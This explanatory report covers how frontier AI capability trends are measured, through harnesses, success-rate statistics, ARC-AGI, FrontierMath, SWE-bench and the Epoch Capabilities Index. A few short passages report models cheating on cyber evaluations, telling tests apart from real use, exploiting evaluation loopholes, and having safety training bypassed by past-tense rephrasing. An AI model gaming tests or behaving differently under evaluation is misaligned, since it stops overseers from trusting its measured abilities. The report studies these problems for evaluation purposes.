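# Trends in frontier AI evaluations: how capabilities and safety risks have grown, and how far the trend lines can be trusted

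## How frontier models are tested and how a trend is drawn from the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of work, such as summarising documents, writing software or answering questions in chemistry. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Testers can draw a trend by running the same evaluation on successive generations of models and plotting the scores against time.

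Companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts.

### From a task to a score

Some of the easiest tests to understand are in cyber security. In a "capture the flag" task, the tester sets up a computer system with a weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind that weakness. The model has to find the weakness, exploit it and return the string.

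A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester puts it inside a harness (many evaluators say "scaffold"). This is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output to it. The harness also determines which tools the model has, for example a command line or a web search. The cycle of command and output goes on until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

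These settings can affect a model's score considerably. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an experiment in which evaluators spent two weeks improving one model's harness, meaning its command-line tool, its instructions and the structure that keeps it on track over long tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, though the underlying model was the same. Evaluators call this kind of work elicitation. In a related comparison, reaching a 25% success rate with AISI's best harness took about 13% of the tokens needed with an unimproved one. A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness and token budget, so two published scores for the same model can differ and both be correct.

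Scores also depend on chance, because a model normally picks its next token partly at random and may solve a task on one attempt but fail on the next. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts at each task. Three successes out of ten make a success rate of 0.3 for that task, and the average over all tasks is the model's score. To show the uncertainty, AISI divides the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks, which gives the standard error. If the rates for 25 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08, or eight percentage points. With a hundred tasks and the same spread, it would be four. Extra attempts at the same tasks help much less, because most of the uncertainty usually comes from which tasks happened to be in the set. The standard error covers only that kind of uncertainty, so it can be very small even when the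 tasks are unrealistic.

Flags are easy to grade because the string either matches or it doesn't, but laboratory protocols are harder. AISI uses language models to score protocols from 1 to 10, where any score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. It has tried selected protocols in a real laboratory to validate the scores, and says it is still working on checking the quality of its automatic graders. Even simple grading can give misleading results if a model gets the right output in a way the tester didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

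The last element is a human baseline, the score or time of people with stated skills on the same tasks. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. A model "60% better than experts" in biology therefore scores about 61%. For cyber work, AISI instead sorts tasks by the experience a person would need and the time an expert would take. Those times are experts' estimates, not measurements, so any error in them also affects a trend in task length.

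### Who runs the tests, and what access they have

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its access depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. It typically uses a model through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's servers. Sometimes it gets this access before the model's release, and sometimes the model has different safeguards from those in the public version. AISI often cannot fine-tune the model, or train it further on its own examples. It can get more access for particular projects. In September 2025, for example, AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

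Companies give testers access voluntarily and can withdraw it. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September 2026 said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review, and AISI said in a letter that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gaps in access leave missing data, so a trend line can go flat simply because the tester never received the strongest model.

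The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps because a model that refuses to write an exploit may well know how. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue on renegotiated terms. By October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was referring to a "Center for Advancing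 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

Two independent organisations supply much of the public data. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks computing power, costs and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, so they test publicly available models and those a company chooses to share early.

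*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside testers often get limited access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Developers have by far the best access to their models. They publish results in system cards, documents that accompany a model and describe how the company trained and evaluated it. A system card can report tests that no outsider could have run, but the company chooses what to include and has a commercial interest in the model. Companies also have models that nobody else sees. Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter that AISI's leadership sent to the British prime minister in November 2026, writes that developers increasingly use their strongest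 models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. If so, a trend based on public release dates would lag the actual frontier by some months.

### AISI's Trends Report as a model case

AISI's report is a good example of this kind of report because its methods are fairly plain and it lists many of its own weaknesses. Published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), it was the institute's first public overview of its results. It pools two years of tests on more than 30 models in cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous work, safeguards and effects on users. The models date from 2022 to October 2025. AISI doesn't name the models or companies because it wants to show the general direction, not rank developers.

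Most of the charts show the best result so far as a step line, which rises when a model beats the previous record and otherwise stays level. This suits a question about the frontier, because a weak new model doesn't change what the strongest one can do. But the line can never fall, so a record set by a lucky run stays in the chart until a better result replaces it. The model names are also removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the steps come from one company or several, or rerun the tests on the same models to check the results.

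AISI plots each model at its first release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later, updated version. If the update improved the model, the early part of the trend line is too high and progress looks slower than it was. AISI therefore says it may be underestimating the pace of progress in places.

It also says that it may be underestimating what models can do at their best, because it does not fine-tune them, gives them less computing power than they could use, and does not always build a harness for the purpose. The slope of the trend would still be right if every generation scored equally far below its best. But the gap may vary, since AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on computing power changes both the scores and how fast the frontier appears to move.

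Test scores can also overstate how well a model would perform in practice, because controlled tests leave out delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into real work. AISI sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but this makes its results harder to check independently. It warns against reading much into small differences between data points and says its report is not a forecast. The trend lines cover results up to October 2025 under AISI's test conditions, and extending them requires further assumptions.

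### Doubling times and success rates

Writers on AI progress often give a growth rate as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days, or 2^(365/d) in a year. A doubling time of 207 days gives a yearly factor of about 3.4, and one of 89 days gives about 17. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in roughly eight months at most, which is a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

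Because growth is exponential, modest disagreements about the doubling time lead to huge differences in forecasts. Shortening the doubling time from 207 to 89 days, a factor of 2.3, makes the yearly growth factor five times as large. After two years, the quantity has grown by a factor of about 12 at the slower rate and nearly 300 at the faster one.

Doubling times make sense for things like task length, which have no upper limit. A success rate stops at 100%, so it needs different treatment. The usual tool is the logistic curve. Give the model an ability a and the task a difficulty b, on the same scale. The probability of success is then

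p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: p/(1 − p) = e^(a − b). Adding a fixed amount to ability always multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, 50% means even odds, and 95% means 19 to 1. So going from 5% to 50% takes the same increase in ability as going from 50% to 95%, because each multiplies the odds by 19. The table continues in both directions with steps of the same size.

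| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| −5.9 | 1 to 361 | 0.3% |
| −2.9 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2.9 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 5.9 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |

Even if a model family improved at a steady rate, its test scores would thus barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off. Scores level off near the top because the test can no longer distinguish between good models, which evaluators call saturation.

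AISI reports that the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. This multiplied the odds of success by at least 12. Multiplying the odds by 12 again, starting from 40%, would raise the success rate to about 89%.

The curve assumes that all tasks fit on a single scale of difficulty, but Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", with models that excel at hard problems and fail at some simpler ones. It also assumes that a strong enough model will score close to 100%, which won't happen if some tasks have wrong answer keys.

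### Capability, speed and risk

What models can do, how fast their capabilities are growing, and how much risk follows are separate questions, though discussions of these results often conflate them. A model may do well on a dangerous task even if progress on that task is slow, and models that improve rapidly from a very low base may remain harmless for years. The rate of progress also depends on what is measured, so a doubling time for task length does not directly measure how fast exam scores are rising.

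Risk is the furthest removed from the test data because it depends on who can use a model, which safeguards apply, what else an attacker would need and how well the target is defended. It also depends on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a completed task is poor evidence of when a system would attempt something similar, how reliably it would succeed, or whether its deployment would allow the harm.

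In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network, and called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). The result may well understate the models' ability, but it probably overstates what an ordinary user could do to a defended company, because the network had no human defenders and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.

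Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. One cause is poor measurement, as when a model answers multiple-choice questions using a shortcut. Another is that some faults only appear in use. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot anticipate everything. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

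The gap can go in either direction, so marking every score down would not correct for it. Benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a model will be at work, because real tasks are messier. But tests may understate dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that, since the start of 2025, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

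## Scores on fixed benchmarks

The best scores on fixed benchmarks have risen steeply since early 2025, on tests as different as visual puzzles and research mathematics. Test conditions also affect the scores, and some tasks turned out to be faulty, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better models.

### What the tasks look like and how far scores have risen

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a model can infer unfamiliar rules. The ARC Prize Foundation runs them and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

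The best ARC-AGI-2 score was 3.0% in May 2025. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task. The record reached 92.5% in July 2026. Cheaper systems did worse. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a public competition scored 24%, at about $0.20 per task.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The model gets no instructions and has to explore each game to find out how it works and what the goal is. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. To score a level, ARC Prize divides the baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result. If people need 20 actions and the model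 needs 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25%. A model that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score 1%, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't finish the games.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a verified score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, under the same conditions as Astra's 62.7%.

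FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

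Humanity's Last Exam is closer to an ordinary exam. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The questions require graduate-level or highly specialised knowledge, and a quick internet search won't answer them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, says it was built because models had saturated MMLU, an older and very popular exam-style benchmark, by scoring over 90%. The best models scored under 10% on the new exam in January 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many benchmarks itself, later measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, but only on the 2,158 questions that don't involve images, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

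### Why scores follow an S-curve

The record score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 37.6% in December and 92.5% seven months later. The second gain was larger in percentage points (about 55, compared with 35), but the odds of success grew by a factor of roughly 20 in each period, from about 1 to 32 to about 1 to 1.7, and then to about 12 to 1. These results are consistent with steady improvement on a test whose scores are most sensitive to changes in ability near the middle of the range. However, three data points are too few to establish a general pattern, and the models differed in cost as well as ability.

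Another seven months at that rate would take the score from 92.5% to about 99.6%. The models would have improved as much as before, but the chart would show a gain of only seven points. At that level a few faulty tasks or unlucky attempts can also outweigh the difference between two models. This is why saturation ends a trend, even if the models keep improving. (The same arithmetic doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3, whose score mixes success with efficiency.)

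Evaluators then switch to something harder. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis replaced three of the tests in its combined index. On one of the new tests, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 11.6%, and several models solved nothing. The index kept Humanity's Last Exam at that point, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows that by October 2026 its nine components included a test called "HLE-Diamond". Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on that test, but HLE-Diamond results can't simply be added to the trend line for the original exam.

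Low scores on a new benchmark are partly a result of its design. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those that the models answered correctly, so the first scores were bound to be low. They showed that experts could still write questions that models failed, but not how often models would fail on questions that weren't selected this way.

Each new ARC benchmark has also lasted less time than the one before. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, notes that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 scores went from 3% to over 90% in about fourteen months, and the ARC-AGI-3 record went from under 1% to 79% in about eight months. Progress may have sped up, or companies may have had more reason to work on this kind of task once the series became famous, and the lifespans alone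 aren't enough to tell which.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both results came from the "Semi-Private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

The disagreement behind these figures began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, officially scored 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees blamed the harness. The model writes out private reasoning before it acts, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

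OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. That estimate and ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games can both be true, because a game is solvable if some people solve it, while the average includes everyone who got stuck or wasted moves.

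OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize largely accepted its point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

A more elaborate harness can raise the score much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games. NVIDIA's harness lets the model write and run code, gives it a memory, and makes it predict the result of each batch of actions. The harness also includes 50 lines of instructions for the task, so it would probably fail Chollet's test. So the same model has scored 13%, 38% and 85% on the same games.

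By the time Astra was released, ARC Prize was using two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

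| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline figures are the best of six runs. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly matters. Even at the lowest setting, Astra scores 34 points higher than it does with the Standard harness at full effort. On the games Astra solved with both, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens. The Standard harness seems to measure, in large part, how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning.

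ARC Prize nevertheless uses the 62.7% score to compare companies' models, because all of them are tested through the same interface. A trend should also compare scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, is still an eightfold increase, but it leaves much more room for improvement than the 99.9% suggests.

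The Standard harness lowers some models' scores more than others, though. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2 a score of 97.7% with its provider's harness, which is about 19 points above its Standard score. The gap for Astra is roughly 36 points, so Fable leads on the Standard harness and Astra leads with the providers' own. The Standard score is the better guide to change over time, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get, but neither is enough to determine which model is more capable.

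### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Some benchmark tasks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, gives a model a real problem to fix in an open-source software project and uses automated tests to check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

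That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Errors on this scale hardly affected the trend when the best models solved a third of the tasks, but once they solve 80%, bad tests could cause most of the remaining failures, and the trend line flattens for reasons unrelated to the models. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Benchmarks that select for difficulty are especially prone to errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question looks hard. Rejecting every question on which models match the key therefore removes good questions and keeps faulty ones.

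Epoch found errors in FrontierMath too, and its corrected version of June 2026 addressed faults in 42% of all the problems. The Tier 4 trend therefore compares a score on the old set with a score on the new one. If Tier 4 had the same share of faults, and every fault made a problem impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the old set would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, the record rose from about 9% to 97.6% in fourteen months. The corrections matter much more for mid-range scores, because under the same assumptions 50% on the old set would have meant about 86% on the sound problems.

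A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the training data included the questions and solutions, because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Such leaks are hard to avoid when problems come from public projects, because the original fixes are public too. If a faulty test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that remembers the original fix also has a large advantage over one that solves the problem independently.

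Benchmark developers usually guard against leaks by keeping some questions private. Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, holds back a set of questions and periodically checks whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. A gap between public and private scores doesn't prove a leak. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones. The difference could reflect familiarity with the public games, or those games may be easier.

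Keeping questions private also doesn't prevent a company from training on similar tasks. A developer could build thousands of small grid games and train its model on them without seeing ARC Prize's hidden ones. The model would really get better at these games, but it might not improve at anything else. The scores don't show how much of the recent gain came from such training.

The broad rise in scores is credible despite these objections, in part because faulty tasks and restrictive harnesses lower scores, while leaks and specialised harnesses raise them. The increase on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 79% between July and November was measured on unpublished games with the minimal harness, so neither memorised answers nor better memory features can easily explain it. Small gaps between rival models and claims about exactly when models passed some level are much less trustworthy. A change of settings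 can make that date months earlier.

### Uneven ability

Models that score high on these benchmarks can still score low on others. Fable 5.2 and Astra have both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 with their developers' harnesses, but Mowshowitz reports scores of 7.2% for Fable 5.2 and 8.6% for Astra on the Legal Agent Benchmark. The best earlier Claude model scored 6.4% on that benchmark, so Fable 5.2 barely improved on it.

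Low scores need as much scrutiny as high ones. Grading rules alone can change a score substantially. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict grading. A model may therefore do most of a job well and still fail it. Whether this matters depends on the work, but a legal document with one serious mistake may be of little use to a client.

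Fable 5.2 also did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by the testing company Andon Labs. It paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble with its memory. It also recognised the test and suspected that suppliers and customers were traps, which made it unusually cautious about money. Part of the poor result may therefore come from its reaction to being tested rather than a lack of business skill.

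In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judges the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and invented facts no longer explain the gap, which makes the weaknesses harder to describe.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results on its benchmark a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. Scale AI similarly says that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not on its own suggest that a model can do research independently.

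## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2 saturate too quickly to show a trend across several generations of models. An index can cover a longer period by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, but a chain of shared tests can still connect them. Epoch AI uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

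### How the index joins benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has an ability a, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − b)))

This is the logistic curve for single tasks with an added slope parameter, which determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% mark. The slope depends largely on the mix of questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models very well, but only within a narrow range of ability, so the curve is steep. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range less precisely, which makes the curve shallow.

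Suppose models A and B take an easy benchmark and score 27% and 88%. Only B takes a hard benchmark, and it scores 27%. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, the curve converts the scores on it to abilities of −1 for A and 2 for B. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, B's score of 27% puts its ability one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The formula then predicts that A would score about 2% on the hard benchmark. A newer model, C, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it an ability of 4. That is five units above A, though the two models have no test in common.

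This answer depends on the slope of the hard benchmark, which Epoch cannot determine from B's score alone. If the slope were 2, the hard benchmark's difficulty would be 2.5 and C's ability would be 3, so C's lead over B would shrink from two units to one. To find the slope, Epoch would need another model's scores on both benchmarks.

In the real calculation, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the frontier's fairly steady rise over time is not built into it. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of the five authors worked there, but Epoch runs the index independently and publishes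 its code.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.7. For the published index, Epoch instead set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

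The same gap in ECI can mean a large or small difference in score, depending on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scores 8% on a FrontierMath set, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 19%. The score more than doubles with a difference of about three ECI points, but the same difference would hardly change the score on a nearly saturated benchmark.

New results can also change old scores, because Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.3 in one Epoch table and 142.7 in a later one. Scores that depend on a very new benchmark could change more. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat and scores give little information about how far the models are from solving the tasks.

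### The frontier since GPT-4

The table lists some of the models that set records on the index. The scores come from several editions, so differences of less than a point mean little.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
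| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at roughly 8 points a year before that date and 15 after. The second paper extends the data back to December 2021, but Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

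A later analysis by Epoch AI starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. It rose 16 points in the roughly thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or nearly 15 a year, so the pace on the index has not clearly changed since the break in 2024.

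The index is much less informative over shorter periods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came out about two weeks apart and differ by 2.4 points, but Epoch's 90% intervals for their scores overlap (142.6 to 147.3 and 145.3 to 148.5).

A kink in a trend line can easily appear by chance, so Epoch compared several explanations of the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes eight candidate fits. They include a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a line that may change slope once. Epoch chose between the straight and the broken line with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For an ordinary least-squares fit it is

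BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared errors. The lowest value wins. A break adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 20 record-setting models, that raises the penalty by 2 × ln 20, or about 6, so the break has to cut the squared errors by at least 26% to be worth including.

Epoch also defined the frontier in four ways, since the choice can affect the slope. One version has a value for every day and carries the last record forward until a model beats it. Another draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Epoch says its main conclusions hold in all four. However, a thousand daily values contain no more information than the few dozen releases they come from. If BIC counts each day as a separate observation, a break has to reduce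 the errors by only about 1.4% to be selected, so a break found in the daily series may have less support than it seems to.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024 in their own search. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so a single detection is weak evidence. The case for a break in the index is stronger now because the frontier has kept up the faster pace for about two years.

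It is less clear whether reasoning models caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* says that the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, months before the release of o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning already fit it. But these dates are imprecise. Epoch dates the acceleration in METR's measure of task length to October 2024 and estimates it at 40% instead of 90%. Reasoning models could still explain most of the later growth even if something else started the faster trend.

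### What a single score hides

An overall score can conceal large differences between fields, so Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main index and re-estimates the models' abilities using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a maths score of 170 does as well on the maths benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170.

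In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GPT-6 Astra led on maths benchmarks, with a score of 170, but not on software engineering, where it scored 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra also had the highest general score, 166. The three-point gap in software engineering equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. It may be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since even the general score of Gemini 3 Pro had an interval of almost seven points, and a field score can be based on as few as two benchmarks.

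The pattern also appears in earlier models, which makes it more credible. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than expected from their general scores. The shortfall in maths may be closing, as the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

These numbers compare language models with each other. Astra's higher score in maths doesn't mean that it is closer to a human expert there than in programming. The order of models also depends on the mix of benchmarks, so more software tests in the index would probably help Claude. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it twice the weight, as Ho and colleagues note, because their method uses the average score on each benchmark rather than the answers to individual questions.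 (Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method for an internal index with many private benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.)

One response is to use several scores. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests, and places groups of people on the same scales. By summer 2026, models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the post warns that this may reflect breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. Models were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks, and human experts still led in fluid intelligence.

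This is more informative than one number but harder to estimate. Four of the ten runs converged to a different solution, which moved the dates at which models pass the human groups by a few months to years.

### Whether every point is worth the same

Rates such as 15 points a year are useful for judging acceleration only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. The Celsius scale has it, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks generally lack it. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

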